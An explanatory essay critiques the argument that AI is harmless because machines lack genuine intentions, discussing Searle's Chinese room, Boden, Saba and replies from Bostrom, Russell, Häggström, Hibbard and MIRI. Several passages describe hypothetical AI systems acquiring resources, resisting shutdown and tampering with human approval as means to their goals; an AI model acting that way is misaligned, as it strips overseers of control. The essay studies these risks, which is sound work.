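# Dismissing AI risk because machines lack genuine intentions

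## The argument and the words it depends on

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot pursue goals harmfully, because machines do not really believe, want or intend anything. The philosophers John Searle and Margaret Boden and the computer scientist Walid Saba have each defended a version of this view. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the risks by cause, separating misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI, from misalignment, where a system pursues outcomes that conflict with what people wanted. A machine's lack of intentions might be a reason to worry less about misalignment, but not about misuse, because the human user intends the harm.

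In its plainest form the argument, or "the dismissal" for short, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems have no genuine intentions.
2. Pursuing a goal harmfully requires genuine intentions.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot pursue goals harmfully.

A genuine intention is a mental commitment to doing something, in the full sense in which people have intentions, and it rests on real beliefs and desires. The second premise, the bridging premise, connects a claim about minds to a claim about danger. If the words keep the same meanings throughout, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

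List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to reject the first premise. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as one, and he applies the same test to machines, people and animals. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, come close to accepting the first premise. They write that AI agents are not known to have mental states in the philosophers' sense, which suggests that they lack genuine agency. Yet they argue that risks to people grow as users hand over control. Much of the risk they list comes from errors and hijacking by outsiders rather than from the pursuit of a goal, so their paper does not refute the bridging premise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to refuting it. They describe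 AI agents as capable of complex goal-directed action without humanlike mental states, and give the example of a robot that navigates a room without anything resembling a person's beliefs about the room.

Concrete cases, such as a chess program or a corporation convicted of manslaughter, bear mostly on the bridging premise that something without intentions cannot steer towards a harmful outcome. Examples can help to settle whether that premise is true. It is harder to settle whether a machine has real beliefs, because philosophers have no agreed test for that.

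### Intention, intentionality, consciousness and goal-directed behaviour

The dismissal often treats four ideas as if they were one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: a plan for the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), the further aim with which someone acts (typing in order to write an introduction), and doing something intentionally (typing these words on purpose). An intention differs from a strong desire because it involves commitment, so someone may badly want to resign without ever intending to.

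Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention. Beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions all have intentionality, and so do words and pictures when people use them to convey what they have in mind.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle identifies consciousness as the state that begins when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and lasts until the person falls asleep again, goes under an anaesthetic or dies. A pain is conscious but, on his account, lacks intentionality because it is not about anything, whereas most of a person's beliefs are about something even when the person is not thinking of them. Searle nonetheless argues, in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, that any unconscious state with intentionality must be one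 that could in principle become conscious. If he is right, a machine incapable of consciousness has no beliefs and therefore no genuine intentions, which would establish the first premise but give no support to the second.

Behaviour is goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and corrects itself when disturbed, whatever the system feels or intends. Philosophers of action treat it as a separate category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, places a spider's purposeful activity on a different level from intentional action.

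The word "agency" does little to settle whether a machine can cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a theory of "minimal agency" that covers bacteria and requires no mental states. The theory excludes robots because it requires an agent to maintain itself through its metabolism, but a robot without a metabolism can still drive into someone.

### Purpose from reasons and purpose from feedback

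Donald Davidson gave the most influential philosophical account of action in 1963. On his view, a person acts intentionally when the act is related in the right way to a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants the room lit and believes that the switch will light it. Her desire and belief cause the movement and also make sense of it from her point of view.

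For Davidson, an act is intentional only if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. His desire led to the man's fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe, the other founder of the modern debate, agreed that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, but she denied that an intention is a cause of the act.

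The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow gave a quite different account in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They looked only at how an object's output relates to its input, not at what goes on inside it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. They define behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock's does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition to reach, even though its maker had a purpose in building it.

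Negative feedback is the most important mechanism in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account. The error, which is the difference between the present state and the goal, controls what the object does next, and the resulting movement makes the error smaller. When the feedback is poor, a light-seeking machine may overshoot a moving lamp. The stronger signal then swings it back too far the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the lamp altogether. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

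They did not discuss the household thermostat, but it fits their definition neatly. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. The error is

*e* = 20 − *T*,

where *T* is the temperature that the sensor measures. The device turns the heating on when *e* rises above 0.5 and off when *e* falls below −0.5. The room ends up near 20 degrees whether it began at 12 or at 17, and if someone opens a window the heating runs for longer. On Davidson's account the thermostat performs no action, since it has no favourable attitudes and no beliefs. On the feedback account its behaviour is purposeful.

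The setting on the thermostat's dial is a functional goal, meaning a state or signal inside a system that steers its behaviour as a desire would. The term does not imply that anything feels or means it. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells an example of Anscombe's that explains what "as a desire would" means. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes the basket, whereas the detective corrects any mismatch by changing his own list. The thermostat's setting works like the shopper's list, because a mismatch leads to a change in the room. Its temperature reading works like the detective's list, since it is the reading that changes when it doesn't match the room.

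Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was vague, and the phrase "may be interpreted" leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. They also saw no difference in kind between the purposes of machines and those of living things, a larger claim than the present question needs. One can reject it and still accept that correction by feedback brings about outcomes reliably. The bridging premise requires that harm come only from purposes of Davidson's sort, and nothing in the account of feedback gives a reason to think so.

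### As-if intentionality and the intentional stance

Searle uses the term "as-if intentionality" for talk of beliefs and desires that is only a manner of speaking. He compares "I am thirsty", which reports a real state that involves a desire to drink, with "my lawn is thirsty", which describes a dry lawn as if it had such a state. He groups his thermostat, which he says "perceives" changes in temperature, with the lawn. Sentences and maps are a separate case because they really are about things, but only because people use them that way. Searle has no objection to as-if talk as long as nobody takes it literally. Every object obeys laws of nature and so behaves as if it had some project, and he warns that, taken literally, this would mean a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. This is a good objection to finding minds everywhere, but the thermostat still differs physically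 from the stone, however we describe them. A thermostat compensates for an open window, whereas a stone that lands on a ledge stays there.

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what an object will do. One can work from its physical make-up or, with less effort, from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Where both are impractical, one can take the intentional stance, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. The method also predicts that a lectern will stay put, if we suppose that it wants to, but this tells us nothing new about the lectern, so he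 doesn't count it as a believer. Thermostats do qualify, with about half a dozen "beliefs", though Dennett plainly regards them as a degenerate case. He holds that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, even though adopting it is a choice.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would set a stricter standard. He allows talk of wants and thoughts only where it unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common, as when an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, as in a thermostat, a simple trigger explains everything and talk of wants and thoughts is not justified.

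Searle, Dennett and Bennett therefore disagree about the first premise, which a reader who sides with Searle can accept. All three can still agree that the thermostat heats the room.

### How "goal" changes its meaning

In conversation, people usually give a shorter version of the dismissal. They say that AI systems have no goals and that nothing can pursue a goal harmfully without having one, so there is nothing to fear. The word "goal" can mean either an aim that someone genuinely has or a functional goal, and the strength of the argument depends on which is meant.

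| Meaning of "goal" | "AI systems have no goals" | "Nothing can pursue a goal harmfully without having one" | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine aim, in both premises | Plausible | True | AI systems do no harm in pursuit of genuine aims |
| A functional goal, in both premises | False: even a thermostat has one | True | Nothing |
| A genuine aim in the first, a functional goal in the second | Plausible | True | Nothing, because the premises are about different things |

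The argument is most tempting when "aims" changes meaning between the premises, because both premises then look right and the sentences have the form of a valid argument. If "aims" means genuine aims throughout, the argument is valid, but its conclusion doesn't address misalignment, because people who worry about misalignment are concerned with the outcomes a system steers toward.

The longer version is open to the same slip. The bridging premise looks obvious if "pursuing a goal" means acting on an intention. But the conclusion is reassuring only if the phrase covers every kind of steering, and in that wider sense the premise needs its own argument. Some people make the opposite error and infer real wants from the word "agent" alone, although one textbook definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it.

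### Three routes to harm

Harm can be the aim itself, a means to some other aim, or a side effect. A man who kills out of hatred wants the death for its own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nephew sets out to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The death is a means, and he would presumably be content with the money alone. A householder who turns on a light without knowing that a burglar is there alerts the burglar as a side effect.

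People sometimes foresee harmful side effects and act anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping for the pay. He does not want the people in the house to suffer, but he still poisons them. If the bridging premise means that harm requires an intention to harm, it is false even of human beings. A defender can fall back on a weaker reading, that harmful pursuit requires some genuine intention, and point out that the man does intend to pump. Only cases in which the system has no genuine intention can test that reading.

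All three routes have counterparts in systems without minds. A homing torpedo steers towards a strike, so harm is its functional aim. Harm is a means when a system selects a harmful step because it brings the functional goal closer. If someone blocks that step, the system may select another that is just as bad. When harm is a side effect, it plays no part in the steering. A thermostat whose sensor hangs in a cold draught will overheat the rest of a nursery, and the device has no signal for the children's discomfort.

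### Four questions for any case

Four questions separate what does the steering from what does the intending:

1. **What plays the part of the goal?** In the thermostat it is the setting on the dial.
2. **What registers progress towards it?** The thermostat has a temperature sensor. A snake that strikes at a frog, in an example from Rosenblueth and colleagues, gets no signal from its prey once the strike has begun, and cannot correct its aim.
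3. **Does the system look ahead?** A thermostat of this simple kind responds only to the present temperature. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Looking ahead matters because a system that predicts the results of its options can select a harmful means before it has ever tried one.
4. **Are there human intentions inside it?** A householder chose the 20 degrees, and a crew fired the torpedo. Where people supply the intentions, a defender of the bridging premise can say that the harm was theirs all along; where nobody does, that reply is not available.

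## John Searle and Margaret Boden: machines with no motives

Searle dismissed the risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that The New York Review of Books published in October 2014. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had argued that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity. Searle replied that computers could not set out to do so on their own, because they have no beliefs, desires or motivations. Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but she argued from needs and feelings rather than from the nature of computation.

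### The Chinese room

Searle's case rests on a thought experiment he published in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). The paper responded to a view he called "strong AI", that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though this was not in the story.

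Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room while people outside pass him papers:

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.

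The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back his answers. With practice, his Chinese answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well. He understands the English stories but still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.

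Running the program has not taught him Chinese, and a computer that runs it has nothing he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the general argument as Searle put it in 1984. Programs work only on the form of symbols (syntax), while minds have meaning (semantics). Syntax is not enough for semantics, so a program alone is not enough for a mind.

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors, and still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant. Several philosophers reply that there would then be two minds in one head, and that we can infer nothing about the other mind from the English speaker's ignorance.

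Another objection is that a computer could learn what words mean if it had a robot's body. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know either of these things. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

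Even on Searle's account, the robot moves about. He also writes that a system can "have human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all". In an interview with Paul Almond (2009), he said that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being with no mental life, though building one might be impossible in practice. Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that perfect performance does not prove understanding. By the same reasoning, a lack of understanding does not limit performance, so the thought experiment gives no reason to expect a mindless machine to be harmless.

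### Computation as something people read into machines

Searle's review adds a distinction between features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks and features that depend on people's attitudes. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives his examples of mountains and molecules, which are observer-independent, and money and marriage, which are observer-relative. Searle puts a machine's computation in the same class as money. When a person consciously adds 2 and 2, the addition is real whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only passes through electrical states, which people interpret as addition. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he says there is "no psychological reality at all" to what happens in the calculator.

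This claim is more radical than the Chinese room argument, in which Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. As the philosopher John Preston reconstructs the argument, computation depends on syntax, and syntax depends on an observer. The content of a mental state does not depend on an observer, so computation alone can never produce it.

Several critics think that Searle exaggerates the observer's role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ned Block's and David Chalmers's objection that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone through different states given different input. Floridi, in a letter answering the review, pointed out that some properties are relational. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but sand is never food, whatever anyone thinks of it.

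We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the question of danger. Searle himself says that the electrical changes in a machine are observer-independent. If someone wires a calculator's output to a valve, the valve opens or stays shut whether or not anyone reads the voltages as numbers. He told Almond that the object in his hand is a knife only relative to an observer, though not just anything can function as a knife. That object can still cut a careless hand, whether or not anyone classifies it as a knife.

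Searle also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, whereas an artificial heart does. To be conscious, an artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate whatever produces consciousness in real brains. He does not claim that only living tissue could do this, and he leaves open how much of the brain's chemistry matters.

Perhaps consciousness is like rain in this respect, but choosing an action is more like doing a sum. A calculator displays the right total even if it only simulates adding, and a machine that only simulates planning can still print a plan that works.

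### From no motives to no danger

Searle writes that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". People design them to behave as if they had a psychology, he argues, but nothing psychological goes on inside them. He therefore concludes that there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us "all by themselves".

Hibbard (2014), *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes a passage in which Searle anticipates the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. Searle agrees that it is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, he says, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But if the worry is that a maliciously motivated superintelligence will destroy us, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and Searle holds that a machine without consciousness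 cannot have real motivation.

If Searle is right about machines and consciousness, his argument is a sound answer to the fear that computers will come to hate people. Hatred is a state of mind, so a computer without a mind cannot hate anyone. Films about vengeful robots encourage this fear, so the point is worth making. But a computer without hatred could still be dangerous, just as the sea can drown a sailor without bearing him a grudge.

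The sea can drown a sailor without malice. Searle needs a further premise to get from "no computer will be malicious" to "no computer will destroy us on its own", namely that only a malicious computer would do it. This is a special case of the bridging premise, and he does not argue for it. It isn't true even of people, since the nephew who kills for an inheritance and the man who pumps poisoned water need not hate their victims.

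Searle's own examples count against the premise too. He grants that an unconscious computer can fly a plane. If its altitude sensor failed, it could fly into a hillside while correcting an error that does not exist, killing the passengers as a side effect and without malice. An unconscious driving program could also make a dangerous manoeuvre as a means to its goal, such as cutting across a pavement because that is the quickest way to its destination. If we judge whether a computer can drive by its behaviour alone, we should judge whether its driving will kill someone the same way.

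### What Bostrom's argument assumes

Bostrom's argument depends on neither malice nor consciousness, so Searle's reply does not defeat it. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points to two passages that Searle does not mention. In one, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In the other, a footnote, he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He believes, against Searle, that it could, but says this seems irrelevant to his book's concerns.

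Bostrom's argument needs a system that is good at finding means to an end, but the system's goal need only be a functional one. One of his examples is a superintelligence with the final goal of calculating the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and anyone who might switch it off threatens the calculation. If the system ranks its options by how many digits each is likely to yield, then in many situations it will give a high rank to options that acquire resources and remove threats. Any harm to people would be a means to calculating pi, which is harmless in itself.

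The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose reply to similar critics MIRI quotes, makes a related point about side effects. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. A small invented example shows why. A factory controller divides 100 units of power between production, *p*, and cleaning the waste water, *c*, so that

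*p* + *c* = 100.

If the controller's objective is to make *p* as large as possible, it sets *p* to 100 and *c* to 0. The river gets no protection because cleaning uses power that could go to production and adds nothing to the objective. The controller doesn't need any attitude towards the river or anything else to do this.

One can also doubt Bostrom's conclusion on other grounds. His pi machine must understand the world well enough to foresee that someone may switch it off, and must keep wanting more digits, in the functional sense, without limit. Engineers may never build such a system, or may build in limits that hold. These doubts concern what machines will be able to do and how people will design them, and a theory of consciousness cannot settle them.

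### Boden's argument from needs

*Robot says: Whatever* (Boden, 2018), an Aeon magazine essay that Boden adapted from a Cambridge lecture, begins with a story by Henry James. Its hero, John Marcher, believes that something sets him apart but cannot work out what it is. He finally learns that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the friend to whom he has been dutifully considerate for years. Boden writes that this makes him different from other people but similar to AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

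Boden does not rely on the Chinese room, which she had criticised in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that people, not brains, understand English, and that Searle was therefore wrong to look for understanding in the man inside the robot's head.

Boden argues in Aeon that computers have no needs, cravings or desires. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions and motivations* summarises her contrast with living creatures, which seek out resources to maintain their existence. Nothing is at stake for a computer in the same way, which is close to the claim that only evolved creatures have interests. She wrote that one computer's apparent anxiety was not real, because "the computer couldn't care less".

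Boden did not think that machines were too stupid to be dangerous. The introduction to her essay says that a lack of "smarts" is not the obstacle to all-powerful AI. She also told The British Academy that some computer systems were already better than the best human doctors at diagnosing certain conditions. When people asked whether robots would take over society, she answered that "they certainly won't want to", according to The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). She explained that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

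A machine can do something without wanting to, as Boden's own medical example shows. A diagnostic system identifies the disease even though it does not care whether the patient recovers. If indifference kept machines from doing harmful things, it ought to keep them from doing useful things as well. People can easily mistake "they won't want to" for "they won't" because we usually predict what people will do from what they want.

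Indifference can even remove a safeguard. A nurse who sees that a treatment is hurting a patient has a reason to stop, because the patient matters to her. A machine to which nothing matters will stop only if its design makes it stop. Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes Boden herself objecting to reliance on computer "carers" because none of them can really care. She was concerned there with the dignity of the people being cared for rather than their safety, but she did not find it reassuring, at least in care homes, that machines don't care.

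Boden's point about needs does rule out one reason for a machine to compete with people, since it will not hoard electricity out of hunger or defend itself out of fear. Replying to the sceptics, Russell suggests a different reason. A sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and gather resources in order to succeed at its assigned task, "not for their own sake". A delivery robot that runs low on power will head for the charging point because it cannot finish its round without electricity, even if it has no needs of its own. How far a more capable machine would go to secure what its task requires is an open question, which Boden's argument does not settle.

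*Meh bots* (2018), an early response on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, accepted that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but found that Boden had not convincingly explained why computers could never have it. It also suggested that she had not adequately addressed the possibility of a robot takeover.

Inman Harvey (2024) defends a position close to Boden's. He argues that engineers have built AI systems as tools for people to use, with no agency or motivations of their own, so we may blame the risks entirely on the human users. That may be right about blame, but people still need to know how dangerous the systems are, just as people living below a dam need to know whether it will hold, whoever would be to blame if it burst.

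### Häggström, Hibbard and MIRI reply to Searle

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the Chinese room argument fails, but he grants it to attack the conclusion Searle draws from it. *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* starts from Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", with "z" for zombie. If a person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, or want to wipe out humanity, her duplicate can come to z-want the same thing. Searle must accept this or take back his admission.

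No one has built such a duplicate, so Häggström adds the example of a chess program. The program assigns a value to each position and adjusts how it calculates that value by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may learn to give a high value to certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this a z-desire that the program has formed on its own, and remarks that the "z" makes no difference to the game. He then asks why a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could not form a z-desire to get rid of the people in its way.

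The chess program shows that a system can acquire a functional subgoal that nobody gave it, but not that a system could acquire one as far-reaching as wiping out humanity, which would take knowledge of the world that a chess program lacks. Searle, however, was discussing machines assumed to be superintelligent. He objected that they would lack the desire, and never said that they would lack the knowledge. Häggström replies that a z-desire would do just as well.

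Hibbard, a computer scientist, writes that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, and he rejects the idea that consciousness matters to it. Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, for reasons unrelated to whether the cars might be malicious. He lists further dangers that require no malice. A system might delude itself about its observations, or tamper with the source of approval for its actions, for instance by modifying the people who give that approval. He also expects people to be careless about such dangers when they use AI to compete with one another.

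Hibbard is less fair when he says Searle has the relation between mind and behaviour backwards. Searle writes that the inner mental processes are what matter, and that if we get those wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". He was describing the project of building an artificial brain, where the whole aim is to reproduce a mind, and was not giving advice on safety. Hibbard doesn't need this criticism, since Searle's own remark about planes and cars is enough to support Hibbard's main point.

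MIRI, a research institute that works on the safety of advanced AI, argues that Searle misdescribes what people fear. It makes the same complaint about the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would remain a tool for a long time because nobody could soon build a machine human enough to be malevolent. In MIRI's view, both men imagine a machine that grows more and more like a person until it resents its makers and rebels. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine gets better at science and planning without becoming like a person. MIRI compares it to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at seizing limited resources.

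MIRI's most concrete example is the firm Knight Capital, which lost 440 million dollars in 2012 when faulty code in its trading algorithms made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes. The case clearly shows that a program can do great damage without malice. It is a weaker example of a machine doing harm by pursuing a goal, because a defect caused the losses, and MIRI does not show that the algorithms were steering towards any outcome that required the losses.

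In his review, Searle denies that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, since it was not conscious of anything. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. Someone in that position would want to know which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and would hardly care whether it meets Searle's definition of a chess player.

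### What a defender of Searle can still say

In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine writes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs, because they don't want anything either. This is true if rising up means rebelling out of resentment. But Levine also divides the work of the nervous system into generating consciousness and performing functions such as processing data and controlling other systems, and he grants that machines can do the latter. Tables can't control anything, so his comparison leaves out the ability that might make a computer dangerous.

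Searle's defenders have a stronger case when they warn against taking as-if talk literally. Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the essay in The Hedgehog Review, is not reassured by Searle, but he thinks the greater danger is our existing habit of behaving as though computers believed and desired things. People who talk of what a machine "wants" may trust it too much, or forget that someone built it and decided how to use it. Searle's distinctions help correct that habit, whether or not he is right about danger.

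A more ambitious defence would link consciousness to ability. Searle told Almond that people and animals need consciousness and intentionality to cope with their surroundings. Perhaps no machine could outwit humanity without them. MIRI concedes that we cannot rule this out, because we don't know what consciousness is for. If it is true, unconscious machines don't pose this particular danger because they are not clever enough. But the Chinese room cannot show that unconscious machines have this limit, since the man in the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. Nor would the limit make conscious machines safe, since they could have real motives, including bad ones.

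Finally, a defender can point to the words "all by themselves". Searle finds it easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every recognisable human in sight. He denies only that computers would set out to do so from their own beliefs and desires. On this reading, the harm always comes from a human intention that the machine carries out.

The concession weakens his argument more than it seems to. Once the robots are running, they will go on killing even if their programmer changes his mind or dies. His intention explains why the program exists, but the program controls what the robots do. Suppose another programmer writes the same code by mistake, while trying to make robots that shoot at dummies on a practice range. Those robots behave in the same way, even though nobody intended anyone to die.

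## Walid Saba's five-step argument, tested on a chess program

Searle says that computers have no real motives, but he does not explain why a machine without motives could not carry out a harmful plan. Walid Saba tries to explain this in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna*, where he argues that a system without beliefs cannot follow such a plan because it cannot tell when it has completed a step. He published the piece on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in 2023 or later, since it cites research from 2023. Saba borrows the name "Aunt Edna" from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and uses it for an ordinary person whom scientists have frightened with their warnings about AI.

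### How the argument runs

Saba takes the warnings about AI to concern a danger that comes from intelligence itself, unlike the harm caused by hurricanes or by people who misuse knives or nuclear energy. He argues that a system is dangerous in this sense only if it can decide on a goal such as the annihilation of humanity, and that deciding requires beliefs, desires and intentions. He says that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have none of these because they only predict text from statistical patterns.

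His argument then supposes that some system, E, can cause harm, and tries to derive a contradiction:

1. E must devise a plan to achieve a goal G, where G is to cause harm.
2. G has subgoals *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ.
3. Before E moves on to *g*₂, it must know that it has achieved *g*₁.
4. To know this, it must know what is true now that was not true before.
5. E cannot decide what is true and what is not, so it cannot cause harm.

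He supports the last step by noting that a language model takes in text but cannot tell which passages are true. It only performs multiplication and weighted addition. Even if such a model could decide on a plan, he writes, it could not tell whether its actions were advancing the plan. He concludes that language models "can never be harmful" on their own, although people who trust everything the models write may come to harm.

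This conclusion goes further than Saba's definition allows. He sets out to show that language models are not dangerous in his special sense, which leaves open whether they can cause damage as a hurricane does, but he ends by denying that they can do any harm at all. His definition would put a mindless system that killed many people in the same class as hurricanes, which people still need to take shelter from.

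### Harm that is no part of the goal

The first step makes harm the goal itself. That fits a homing torpedo, but it leaves out harm as a means or a side effect. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence* quotes an example of a side effect from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. MIRI's *The Problem* gives an example of harm as a means. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Bostrom argues that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

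Newport complains that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would build a superintelligent machine. That is a reasonable objection to a forecast of doom, but the point about side effects does not depend on superintelligence, since builders of ordinary intelligence also kill ants as a side effect of their work.

Saba could repair his first step by letting G be any goal whose pursuit does harm along the way. Nothing in the other steps depends on G being harmful, so they apply equally to moving a ball and building a skyscraper. The repaired argument therefore implies that a language model cannot carry out any plan, harmful or useful, that requires it to finish one step before starting another. This claim is much bolder than the original and easier to test.

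### A queen sacrifice in numbers

A chess program carries out plans of several steps, and we can inspect everything it does. Many programs use a method called minimax. The program works out the positions that could arise a few moves ahead and scores each one. It then chooses the move with the best result, assuming the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program.

Take an invented position with White to move. Letters name the columns of the board and numbers name the rows.

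- White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3.
- Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on d8, a knight on a4 and pawns on g7 and h7.

Suppose the program counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight and 1 for a pawn. White has 15 points and Black has 19, so the position scores −4 for White. Checkmate, an attack on the king that the other side cannot escape, scores 1,000.

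A program that looked only at the position after its own next move would take the undefended knight on a4, because that raises the score to −1 and no other move raises it at all. Minimax looks further. If *m* is White's first move, *r* is Black's reply, *f* is White's second move and *s* is the score of the position that results, the value of *m* is

*V*(*m*) = min over *r* of [ max over *f* of *s*(*m*, *r*, *f*) ].

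Three of White's possible first moves come out as follows:

| White's first move | Black's best reply | White's best second move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes the knight on a4 | Pawn takes the knight on h6 | No capture available | 12 − 16 = −4 |
| Knight to f7, attacking king and rook | King moves to g8 (forced) | Knight takes the rook | 15 − 14 = +1 |
| Queen to g8, attacking the king | Rook takes the queen (forced) | Knight to f7, checkmate | +1,000 |

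The program therefore moves its queen to a square where Black can capture it. After the rook takes the queen, White has 6 points against Black's 19, a score of −13. The program still chooses this move because it compares only the positions at the end of each line. Losing the queen is a means to checkmate, even though the scoring rule subtracts nine points for it.

The sacrifice works because it draws the rook to g8. If the knight went to f7 at once, the king could escape to g8, but the rook now blocks that square. A human player would call luring the rook a subgoal. Plain minimax keeps no list of subgoals, but a programmer can easily have it save the best line it finds. After Black's reply, the program compares the board with the saved line. If the rook is on g8, the first part of the plan is complete and the program plays the knight to f7. Otherwise, it searches again. At the end, it checks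 whether Black's king is under attack and whether Black has any legal moves.

These comparisons serve the function that Saba assigns to knowledge, since they let the program detect that it has completed one stage and move on to the next.

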